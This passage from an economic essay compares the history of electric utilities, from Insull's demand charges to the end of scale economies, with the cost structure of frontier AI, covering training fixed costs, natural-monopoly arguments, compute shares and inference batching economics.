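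McGuire and Granovetter give figures for how well this worked. Industry's share of Insull's load rose from 25 percent in 1895 to 50 percent in 1899. Over about five years he tripled his output while his load doubled. If "load" means peak demand here, his load factor rose by half. The coal he burned per kilowatt-hour fell by 80 percent between 1896 and 1903. If that figure is right, much of the saving must have come from better piston engines and fuller use of them, because his first large turbines started up only in 1903. His price fell from 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1897 and 2.5 cents in 1909.

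Henry Doherty, another utility executive, disagreed with Insull. He wanted to serve only the customers who would use a plant's capacity most profitably. At a trade association's meeting in 1902, he physically wrestled one of Insull's allies for the chalkboard. Doherty's approach might well have produced profitable companies, but it would have left far more customers to isolated plants and small neighborhood systems.

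### The demand charge

Insull used the demand charge to compete for factories without giving every customer the same low price. Under this system, customers pay for the highest rate at which they use power as well as for the energy they use. The meter typically records this peak as the highest average over any 15 minutes of the month.

Neufeld compares two versions, which he calls Hopkinson and Wright rates after the English engineers John Hopkinson and Arthur Wright. Under his Hopkinson rate, a customer pays $2.50 a month for each kilowatt of maximum demand and 5 cents for each kilowatt-hour. A customer who peaks at 1 kilowatt and uses 300 kilowatt-hours in a month pays $2.50 plus $15, or $17.50. Under his Wright rate, a customer pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour up to the amount that 50 hours at peak demand would use, and 5 cents per kilowatt-hour after that. The same customer pays $5 for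 the first 50 kilowatt-hours and $12.50 for the other 250, which is also $17.50. The two bills differ only for customers whose monthly use is below that 50-hour amount.

The factory-like customer in this example pays an average of 5.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A shop with the same 1-kilowatt peak that uses only 60 kilowatt-hours pays $5.50, or 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The official justification for the charge was that customers with high peaks need more generators, which somebody has to pay for. But the charge applied to a customer's own peak, whenever it occurred. A church that lit its lamps on Sunday morning paid the same per kilowatt as a shop whose peak fell at dusk on a winter weekday, although the church used capacity that was otherwise idle and the shop drew power when the system was under heavy load. Economists who thought the charge was meant to recover the cost of serving the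 system's peak regarded it as a mistake and could not explain its popularity. *Demand Charges* (LeBel, Weston and Sandoval, 2020) allows one historical exception to this criticism, the factory that ran at a nearly constant rate, because its own peak was bound to coincide with the system's.

Neufeld argues that the demand charge was price discrimination, meaning that a seller charges customers according to what they will pay, rather than a failed attempt to reflect the utility's costs. It suited a market in which the utility's main competitor was the isolated plant. An owner who generated power had to buy an engine large enough for the building's own peak, whatever hour it came, and then pay for fuel, so the cost of self-supply had the same two parts as the utility's bill. The utility could charge the church for its peak despite having spare capacity on Sundays, because a private engine would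 have cost the church even more. The factory could keep its own engine busy all day, which made generating its own power cheap, and the demand charge gave it a low average price.

Insull also had a financial stake in Wright's patents, which he mentioned at an industry meeting in 1898 while members debated whether to charge by peak demand or by time of day. But one man's patents can't explain how widely the rates spread between 1905 and 1915. The competition Neufeld describes affected nearly every utility that wanted industrial customers.

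His reading also implies that central stations weren't much cheaper than some isolated plants, or they would have had little need for prices that tracked the cost of self-supply so closely. Their cost advantage was large over a shop or a small hotel but probably small over a big factory, at least until the larger turbines arrived.

### Did politics decide it?

The sociologists McGuire and Granovetter think economic histories make the victory of central stations look too inevitable. They point out that isolated plants, neighborhood systems, combined heat and power plants, and street railways selling spare current were all thriving between 1900 and 1905. In their account, a group of executives around Insull, many of whom had worked together under Edison, used its control of the industry's trade associations to favor large, privately owned companies devoted to selling electricity.

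Their main evidence concerns a study of utilities that the National Civic Federation, a group of business, labor and public figures, carried out from 1905 to 1907. Electric companies, their executives and their suppliers paid almost all of the $150,000 cost. The Federation's secretary told a fundraiser to tell donors they were supplying ammunition against municipal ownership. Private utilities refused to open their books to the investigators. The committee also borrowed its accounting method from New York Edison. That method counted a plant's coal and labor as costs of its electricity but gave no credit for the steam that heated buildings, which left out the main advantage of many small plants. The Federation then promoted state regulation of private monopolies, although early reviewers had found the study inconclusive.

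The rules that followed could hurt isolated plants directly. In Massachusetts, which already had a state commission, regulators barred isolated plants from selling power across a street. This was a serious handicap because it kept them from pooling customers whose demand peaked at different times, and pooling was much of what made central-station power cheap. McGuire and Granovetter say that Insull's group knew of the rule by 1904.

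Private pressure could also obstruct private plants. Giberson's *Cogeneration Vs. Monopoly Electric Utility Service, Circa 1909* reprints a letter about two adjoining office buildings in New York. One had its own plant and agreed to supply the other for less than New York Edison charged. The city approved the wiring, but the fire insurers' board refused its certificate and eventually admitted that it had an agreement with New York Edison. New York Edison also threatened to have the contractor jailed. The obstruction failed, as both buildings found other insurance and completed their two-year contract. This account comes from one anonymous letter in a magazine devoted to isolated plants.

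There is strong archival evidence that Insull's circle tried to shape the industry, but the evidence that its efforts caused the decline of isolated plants is much weaker. The Federation's study was mainly about whether cities or investors should own utilities, and McGuire and Granovetter themselves found little sign that utility executives had started it. Lobbying by trade associations also can't explain why the heat rate fell from 92,500 to 20,700. Restrictions on selling to neighbors can't explain why factories that used all their own power gave up their generators. If those restrictions had been the main cause, plants that never sold power should have survived in large numbers, but most of their share had gone by 1970.

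Politics better explains who owned the shared plants. McGuire and Granovetter note that public ownership became normal in Germany, the Netherlands and Scandinavia, and that plants producing both heat and electricity became the dominant type across much of northern Europe. Those countries could buy the same turbines and also ended up with shared supply, but they differed in who owned the plants and how the waste heat was used. In *The Economics of Electricity Networks*, Hausman and Neufeld similarly argue that networks were very valuable but hard to control, and that the interaction of the two shaped the industry's structure, often through government action.

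So economies of scale explain why a few large plants replaced many small ones, but they don't explain well why the large ones were privately owned. For AI, evidence of falling costs supports the prediction that a few organizations will run the biggest systems much more than it supports the prediction that those organizations will be companies like OpenAI.

### When bigger stopped being cheaper

The efficiency gains eventually ran out. Between 1960 and 1970, the average size of American thermal plants more than doubled, but the average heat rate fell only from 10,800 to 10,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, a saving of less than 3 percent. Much of the earlier progress had come from hotter steam at higher pressure, and by the 1960s engineers were nearing the limits of what affordable metals could withstand.

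In 1976, Christensen and Greene published the best-known test of whether large electric companies still had lower costs. They compared American firms of different sizes in 1955 and in 1970, using a translog cost function, which allows economies of scale to be strong for small firms and weak or absent for large ones. Comparing firms within a single year separates most of the effect of size from the effect of invention. In 1955, nearly every firm could still have lowered its average cost significantly by growing. By 1970, most of the country's electricity came from firms so large that further growth would have done little to lower their average cost. Christensen and Greene concluded that efficient production did not require a small number of extremely large firms, and that policies to promote competition in generation would not sacrifice economies of scale.

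According to *Electric Utilities* (Huettner and Landon, 1978), the cost curve flattened at about 19.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or roughly 3,800 megawatts of capacity. That is more than three times the 5.9 billion kilowatt-hours that all the country's central stations produced in 1907. By 1983, national output was 2,310 billion kilowatt-hours, enough for more than a hundred firms of that size, although a single city did not have room for that many.

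Huettner and Landon thought Christensen and Greene had overstated the cost advantage of large firms. The earlier study treated each holding company as one firm, however loosely its subsidiaries worked together, and did not allow for differences in how fully companies used their plants. It also covered only generation, which accounts for about half of a utility's costs. Huettner and Landon examined 74 utilities in 1971 and measured size by capacity and utilization instead of output alone, because a utility has to build enough capacity to meet peak demand. They found that production costs per kilowatt-hour fell and then rose again as firms got bigger. Their coefficients put the lowest-cost size at around 1,500 megawatts, less than half the size at which Christensen and Greene's cost curve flattened.

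The two studies disagree about whether the largest producers had higher costs or merely no lower ones, but later work supports their shared finding that the largest producers had no cost advantage. In *Returns to scale in electricity generation*, Bernstein and Parmeter (2019) repeated two influential studies with newer data and a method that assumes no particular shape for the cost curve. Their estimates of economies of scale varied with the method, but they found that these economies declined from 1955 to 1996. Thompson (1996) estimated that utilities produced about 75 percent of their output at constant or rising average cost.

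Local wires, unlike generation, still favored a single company. Thompson found that average costs fell significantly when a utility sold more power to the same number of customers in the same territory. A second network along the same streets would split those sales and raise average costs for both. When sales and customer numbers grew together within a territory, however, average costs fell only slightly, and he did not find that savings in delivery offset the rising cost of procuring power. Defenders of the traditional utility replied that owning plants and wires together still saved money, because one company could plan and coordinate them. If so, the whole business might remain a natural monopoly even after generation on its own had stopped being one.

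The end of economies of scale was not enough to spread ownership. Utilities still owned the wires, and in most places competitors had no right to sell power over them. In 1970, when greater scale already no longer lowered unit costs, utilities made 93 percent of American electricity, and by 1979 they made 97 percent. Their share began to fall only in the 1980s, after the 1978 law on independent generators.

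## Fixed costs: what it takes to train a frontier model

Bigger turbines made electricity cheaper by burning less coal per kilowatt-hour. Training an AI model has a different economy of scale. The developer pays for training once and can then use the same weights to serve ten customers or a billion. More customers require more chips for inference, as more lamps required more coal, but they add nothing to the cost of training.

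Write F for the cost of developing a model and c for the cost of serving one customer for a year. Serving q customers then costs

C(q) = F + c × q,

and the average cost per customer, F/q + c, keeps falling however large q becomes. If two developers each train a model and serve a and b customers, they spend 2F + c(a + b) between them, while one developer could serve everybody for F + c(a + b). By Joskow's definition, a market that a single model can serve is a natural monopoly at every size. Power generation stopped being one when demand outgrew the largest efficient firms.

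But the saving from having one developer is always F, so it becomes a smaller share of the total cost as the market grows. Suppose F is $5 billion. If serving the customers costs another $5 billion, two developers spend $15 billion where one would spend $10 billion. If serving them costs $500 billion, the second developer adds only about 1 percent to the total. So an industry can meet the definition of natural monopoly and still have room for many firms.

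The developer also has to pay F repeatedly. A utility could run a turbine for decades, but a developer whose model has fallen behind must train another to keep its customers. If a model costs $500 million to train and stays competitive for six months, the developer spends $1 billion a year to hold its position.

### The final run and the research behind it

Public estimates of a model's cost usually cover only the final training run, which produces the weights that the developer releases or sells access to. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put that cost at $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, counting energy and the share of the chips' working life that the run used up. Other methods give much higher numbers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate of $130 million for Gemini Ultra's compute.

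The cost of the largest runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts more recent estimates, in which the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the cost has only about doubled each year since then. Growth may have slowed, or the database behind the chart may be missing the costliest runs. Data on closed models are limited after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

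Developers use most of the compute that goes into a new model before the final training run starts, to test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They used an earlier estimate for OpenAI and, for the other two, documents the companies published when they sold shares in Hong Kong.

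| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

These shares are rough estimates. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated how many calculations each final run took, guessed what fraction of the chips' peak speed it achieved, and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Even if the shares are off by a factor of two, the final run is well under half of the compute cost of developing a model.

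More recent figures are much larger, though they include inference as well as training. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

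Staff and data also add to the fixed cost, and companies that can afford more compute can get both more easily. Korinek and Vipra explain that researchers prefer employers with enough chips for ambitious work, so a new company has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay to join Meta. Free data has become scarcer. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites blocked the programs that OpenAI uses to collect text. Developers can partly replace such text with data that their own models generate, but they then have to spend more on compute.

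### What the hyperscalers are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the hyperscalers' total for 2020 at $97 billion.

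These sums are a misleading measure of the price of competing in frontier AI, because the machines also run finished models, recommend videos, choose advertisements and serve cloud customers unconnected to frontier models, and because a developer can rent them. Epoch AI estimates that a data center drawing one gigawatt costs $38 billion to build and equip. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so building the same capacity would have cost it around $72 billion. By renting, it avoided needing that money up front.

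A company can also recover money spent on chips more easily than money spent on research. In 2026 Elon Musk's xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center xAI had built for its own models, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If xAI had quit AI entirely, it could still have collected the rent, but it would not have gotten back what it spent training its older models. Economists call a cost sunk if a company cannot get it back by leaving the business. Sunk costs discourage newcomers much more than recoverable costs do.

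But the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than a power plant. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending goes on short-lived assets, according to Axios' *Meta and Microsoft report ballooning AI expenses* (2026). Google told investors that servers and networking equipment, which make up about 65 percent of its technical spending, generally last six years. Owners have to keep replacing these machines, and developers that rent them will cover that cost in the rent.

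### Ten million users, then a billion

Suppose developing a frontier model and keeping it current costs $5 billion a year, about what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024. Suppose too that each user pays $60 a year and costs $40 a year to serve. The per-user figures are invented to illustrate how much depends on the size of the market.

| | 10 million users | 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|
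| Development cost per user, with one developer | $500 | $5 |
| Cost of serving each user | $40 | $40 |
| Total cost per user | $540 | $45 |
| Revenue left after serving all users | $200 million | $20 billion |
| Developers that can break even | 0 | 4 |

With 10 million users, even a monopolist loses money at this price. With 1 billion, four developers of equal size can each cover their costs, but if a fifth took an equal share, all five would lose money. The four together spend $60 billion to serve people whom one developer could serve for $45 billion, so the market is still a natural monopoly even though it supports four firms. Customers would not necessarily gain from a merger, because nothing would force the surviving company to pass on the $15 billion saving.

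Four is a maximum, because competition could push the price below $60. If users thought the models were interchangeable, developers would undercut each other until the price was close to $40, and none would recover its development costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought in November 2024 that the leading developers were close to it, since their prices seemed barely to cover the cost of running the models.

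Anthropic's accounts suggest this has changed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure, apparently including training, equaled 55 percent of that revenue, so customers must be paying well above the cost of serving them.

The number of viable developers is just as sensitive to the fixed cost. The billion users would support one company if development cost $20 billion a year, and forty if a company could produce an acceptable model for $500 million.

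### The argument for natural monopoly

Korinek and Vipra describe rising investment requirements as "a growing force towards natural monopoly". Written out with the assumptions it needs, the argument goes like this:

1. Developing a frontier model costs about the same however many customers use it.
2. That cost is rising faster than the revenue available to pay for it.
3. A company that doesn't pay most of that cost can't keep its customers.
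4. Therefore the market will support fewer and fewer developers, and in the end perhaps only one.

Korinek and Vipra do not endorse the conclusion. They say the market is growing along with the cost, and nobody knows which will grow faster. They also think AI lacks one of the forces that concentrated social media. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up.

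The first premise is largely sound. A developer pays extra to adapt a model to a particular use, such as medicine, but far less than it paid for the original model. One model can also check code, edit prose and plan holidays, so its developer can spread the cost across industries as well as customers.

The claim that costs are growing faster than revenue has looked weak so far. Both companies' revenue has grown faster than their spending on compute, though OpenAI's only slightly. According to Epoch AI, after each company reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, though Anthropic's rate had slowed to sevenfold from July 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue then jumped from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz reports that its growth slowed again in the third quarter. If revenue had kept growing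 faster than costs while F stayed in proportion to compute spending, the number of developers the market could support would have been rising.

### Why a larger market may not make room

The economist John Sutton gave a reason to doubt that it would. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), he compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. In industries such as salt and sugar, where brands mattered little, a larger market could support many more firms because the cost of setting up a factory stayed the same. In industries such as soft drinks and breakfast cereals, the leading firms in larger markets spent more on advertising. A newcomer had to match that spending, so a few firms could keep most of the sales however large the market became. Sutton called these costs endogenous, meaning that firms set them by competing. He later applied the same reasoning to research and development.

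In the example above, suppose the market doubles to 2 billion users. If development still costs $5 billion, there is room for eight developers. But if each developer doubles its research budget to win the new users, there is still room for only four.

Much of what AI developers do fits this account. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. Some smaller developers have stopped competing at the frontier. In 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of one of them, Inflection AI, and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models played an important part in all three deals.

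Sutton's theory predicts a few large firms, though, not necessarily one. It also applies only if improvements come mainly from fixed costs. If a better product costs much more to make per unit, some customers will choose a cheaper one, and the firm that spends most on research cannot take the whole market. AI partly fails this condition, because a model gives better answers when it reasons at length first, and the developer pays for that reasoning each time. Meta told investors that its Muse model was very compute-intensive to run, but that it expected to make the model more than ten times as efficient within a year.

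For research spending to concentrate ownership, the race also has to cover most of the market. A company that specialises in something the leaders neglect can survive on a smaller budget. MiniMax, for example, earned about a third of its 2025 revenue from Hailuo, a family of models that make video. If AI splits into many such specialties, research spending will concentrate ownership much less than if companies compete to build one general model.

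### Followers spend less and earn less

The remaining premise is that nobody can compete without paying nearly the full cost of a frontier model. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking in which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. One was xAI, which reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in under 20 months. A dominant firm without serious rivals would have had much less reason to update its models so often.

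Followers can save money because they know what has already worked. They read published results, hire people from the leaders, study how the best models behave and sometimes train on those models' output. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this in the share of compute each company used for final runs. A follower should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its compute. MiniMax's 22.6 percent fits the prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent is close to OpenAI's share. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without them, it would be about 12 percent, although that is probably too low because the calculation still counts the research behind those models. The test is inconclusive, as Denain and Wu say.

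MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did on research and training compute, and both produced models that people pay for. But they sell into a much smaller market. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A model that trails only slightly in tests can earn far less, because customers who rely on AI for expensive work have good reason to pay for the best one. Some of the revenue gap surely reflects lower prices in China and foreign customers' distrust of Chinese suppliers, so it overstates what quality alone is worth.

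Matching an old model is therefore much cheaper than matching the current one, and falling prices widen the difference. When the price of GPT-4-level ability drops by 92 percent, a newcomer can reach that level cheaply but will earn little from it. The leaders' older models lose value just as fast, so the leaders must keep paying for new ones.

A lead could also become harder to overcome. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer uses its best model to do research on the next. If each model speeds up the work, and the remaining problems don't get harder too quickly, the leader pulls further ahead each time. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core plan is to complete such a loop, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Turbines were not used to design better turbines, so the history of electricity offers little guidance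 about what would follow.

### How much of the world's compute the developers use

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute operating at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. That is a smaller share than might be expected if only a few developers could afford frontier AI.

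The estimate starts from OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which could power the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s worldwide, but installing chips takes time, so only 12 to 16 million were probably running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, or 20 to 30 percent of the total. Cloud companies used perhaps another 5 percent to sell the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Google and Meta owned a third of the world's supply, and Epoch AI guessed that their frontier laboratories used about half of that. This guess is the weakest step in the estimate, because neither company discloses how it divides its chips.

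OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled each year. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute and kept growing at the faster rate, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Growth in the world's supply may since have slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that global compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that slower growth continued and the two companies kept up their own pace, they would reach 80 percent sooner.

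The leading developers could not keep up that pace for long. Once they used most of the world's chips, their compute could grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI calculated that, even with better chips, fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, and otherwise the leaders will have to slow down.

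For now, this leaves room for newcomers. A company with enough money can rent a large cluster, because most chips are used for something other than frontier AI. But renting is getting harder, and prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic signed new contracts. A small developer could be priced out even if it needed far less compute than they did. Ownership would then become concentrated because of a chip shortage, which more factories could relieve, rather than because of natural monopoly.

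### How anyone could tell that scale had stopped paying

Larger power plants stopped saving fuel because hotter steam needed metals that cost too much. Spreading the cost of a model over more users has no such physical limit, but the benefit of spending more on the next model could run out. If a $10 billion model were no more useful to customers than a $1 billion one, the leading developers would gain nothing by spending more, and F would stop growing with the market.

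The best evidence would come from comparing AI developers in the same year, much as Christensen and Greene compared electric companies of different sizes. Researchers would check whether developers with larger research budgets could charge more, or sell the same quality for less. If a company with a tenth of the leaders' budget kept winning the same customers at the same prices, the extra spending would no longer be giving the leaders an advantage. Hardly anyone has the data for this yet. Denain and Wu had to rely on share-sale documents, and Anthropic's filing should make such comparisons easier.

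A halt in spending would be harder to interpret. The forecasts that Vanguard collected have the hyperscalers' capital spending levelling off at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce instead expects spending by nine American and Chinese companies to grow 60 percent in 2027. If spending does level off, the companies may have run short of money, which would not show that larger models had lost their advantage. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after its operations and capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the past year. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day in October even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

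The length of training runs may provide an earlier sign. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, partly because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027. After that, they can keep increasing training compute at the same rate only by adding chips faster, which would favor the companies with the largest clusters. If a developer could afford to add chips faster but chose not to, and lost no customers, that would be good evidence that more training compute was no longer worth the money.

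## Utilization: what it costs to run a model on your own machines

In the earlier example of four competing developers, serving each user cost a fixed $40 a year. The actual cost of inference depends heavily on how many people are using the same machine at once. Shared suppliers therefore have an advantage over private owners, as they did in electricity, but even a fairly small supplier can get most of that advantage.

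### One user wastes most of a chip

An AI chip keeps a model's weights in memory and does arithmetic in separate circuits. To produce one token, it has to move every weight from the memory to those circuits, and then do so again for the next token. Moving the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic for a single request. But once a weight has arrived, the chip can use it for hundreds of requests before fetching the next one, so processing requests together in a batch saves money.

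Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, put this into a formula. Suppose a model has N weights of p bytes each, and a chip can read M bytes and do S calculations per second. With b requests in the batch, producing one token for each of them takes the longer of two times:

reading the weights: p × N / M

doing the arithmetic: 2 × N × b / S

The 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per request.

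Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 8 billion weights of two bytes each. An Nvidia H100 can read 3.3 trillion bytes and do about 1,000 trillion calculations per second. For each token, the chip takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one request. A person using the chip alone gets about 200 tokens a second, and the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time. If the chip processes 300 requests together, the arithmetic also takes 4.8 milliseconds, so the chip produces 300 tokens in the time it took to produce one.

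The two times are equal when b = p × S / (2 × M), which is about 300 on an H100. The formula doesn't include N, so the number is the same for small and large models, provided that the model uses all its weights for every token. Beyond about 300 simultaneous requests, each step takes longer and the cost per token stops falling, which ends the economies of scale from sharing the weights. Erdil therefore advises sending the extra requests to another machine.

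Conversations also have costs that users can't share. The chip stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation and reads them again for each new token. For Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model with 123 billion weights, these results take up 36 gigabytes in a conversation of 100,000 tokens, while the weights take up 244. Once the batch holds more than seven such conversations, the chips spend more time reading stored results than reading weights. Erdil calculates that this reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens with chips at $2 an hour, and adding users doesn't lower that cost. Private owners therefore lose less by not sharing when they work with long documents or run long agent sessions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reduces this cost in its models by compressing the stored results to about a sixth of the size.

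### Models with many experts

Some of the largest open-weight models need much bigger batches. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 groups of weights, called experts. A small routing step picks eight of them for each token, and one further expert handles every token. This mixture-of-experts design saves a lot of arithmetic, but different requests need different experts, so each read of a weight from memory serves fewer requests.

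If routing were random, the chance that none of b requests needed a particular expert would be (1 − 8/256)^b. Erdil uses this approximation, as does *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025). The approximation gives the following figures.

| Requests in the batch | Share of experts the chips read | Average requests sharing each of those experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1 |
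| 8 | 22% | 1.1 |
| 32 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 128 | 98% | 4 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 32 |
| 9,600 | 100% | 300 |

Serving 32 users at once requires the chips to read about twenty times as many experts as serving one user, so sharing cuts the reading per user by only about a third. Reading and arithmetic take equally long when each expert handles 300 requests, and an operator would need around 9,600 simultaneous requests for every expert to reach that number. These figures assume that requests are spread evenly across experts, but real routing is less even. Mazurek and Schreiber found that a batch of 32 ran faster than their model predicted because the requests used fewer experts.

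Memory often limits the batch to well below 9,600. Mazurek and Schreiber calculate that 32 H100s can hold about 279 DeepSeek-V3 conversations of 32,768 tokens each. A bigger cluster can hold more, and each of its chips has fewer experts to store and read.

Waiting time is another limit. Goedecke, in *Why DeepSeek is cheap at scale but expensive to run locally*, explains that servers typically collect requests for 5 to 10 milliseconds before running a batch, but may wait as long as 200 milliseconds to fill a large one. A server with few requests has to keep its users waiting or run with little work for most experts. A very large model may also need its layers divided among chips that work in sequence, and the later chips are idle until work reaches them. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 doesn't quite fit in the 640 gigabytes of a server with eight H100s. So it would be inefficient for one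 person even if that person owned all the necessary chips.

### From hourly cost to cost per token

A chip costs its owner about the same each hour whether or not anyone is using it. The cost per million tokens is therefore

hourly cost × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600).

Imagine a server that costs $20 an hour and can produce 10,000 tokens a second when full.

| Share of capacity used | Tokens per day | Cost per million tokens |
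|---|---|---|
| 100% | 864 million | $0.56 |
| 50% | 432 million | $1.11 |
| 25% | 216 million | $2.22 |
| 5% | 43 million | $11.11 |
| 1% | 8.6 million | $55.56 |

Utilization can easily fall to 5 percent. An office that works 40 hours a week leaves its server idle for three-quarters of the time. If the staff use a fifth of the server's capacity while they are at work, average use is just under 5 percent.

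The formula gives a similar gap when applied to Erdil's estimates for DeepSeek-V3. The fastest arrangement for a single user needs 14 H100s and produces 215 tokens a second, which costs $36 per million tokens at $2 per chip-hour. An arrangement of 54 H100s that serves 247 requests at once costs $1.10 per million tokens. The single user pays partly for speed, since each of the 247 requests gets only 116 tokens a second.

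DeepSeek V4 Pro, a later model with 1.6 trillion weights, follows the same pattern on newer chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of 11 cents per million tokens with about two coding sessions running at once, 2.9 cents with about 80 and 0.8 cents with about 415. These costs are low partly because they count every token the system reuses from earlier in a session and assume a hyperscaler's own cost for its chips. They can't be compared with prices for output tokens, but they still show how much the cost per token falls as more sessions run at once, about fourteenfold between two sessions and 415.

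The example's server price of $20 an hour is close to what eight H100s cost to rent in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October. Eight chips would cost about $22 an hour at the $2.74 transaction price and $28 at the advertised price. According to IntuitionLabs, Amazon's cloud listed an eight-H100 server at $55.04 an hour without a commitment. At that price, the example's cost per million tokens would be $1.53 at full use and about $31 at 5 percent use.

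SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the typical contract price to rent an H100 rising from $1.45–1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, with chips for immediate hire sold out from February. Higher rents also raise costs for companies that sell tokens from shared machines, but those companies spread the increase over many more tokens.

### A 36-fold difference on the same chip

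In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured these effects on real hardware. Patil, an engineer at the American insurer GEICO, did the research independently of the company. Patil ran three open-weight models on H100s rented from Microsoft's cloud at a list price of $6.98 per chip-hour. Simulated users sent requests, each with 512 tokens of input and 256 of output, at average rates from 1 to 200 per second. Llama 3.1 8B on a single chip gave these results.

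| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Typical wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | $1.54 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

The cost fell 24-fold. The largest fall, 36-fold, was for Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with its weights compressed to one byte each. Llama achieved almost all of its saving by the time the load reached 25 requests per second, and higher loads mainly made users wait longer.

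Patil calls one request per second "near idle", but that is 86,400 requests a day, and many private servers would receive far fewer. At one request every ten seconds, Llama's output would cost about $76 per million tokens by the formula.

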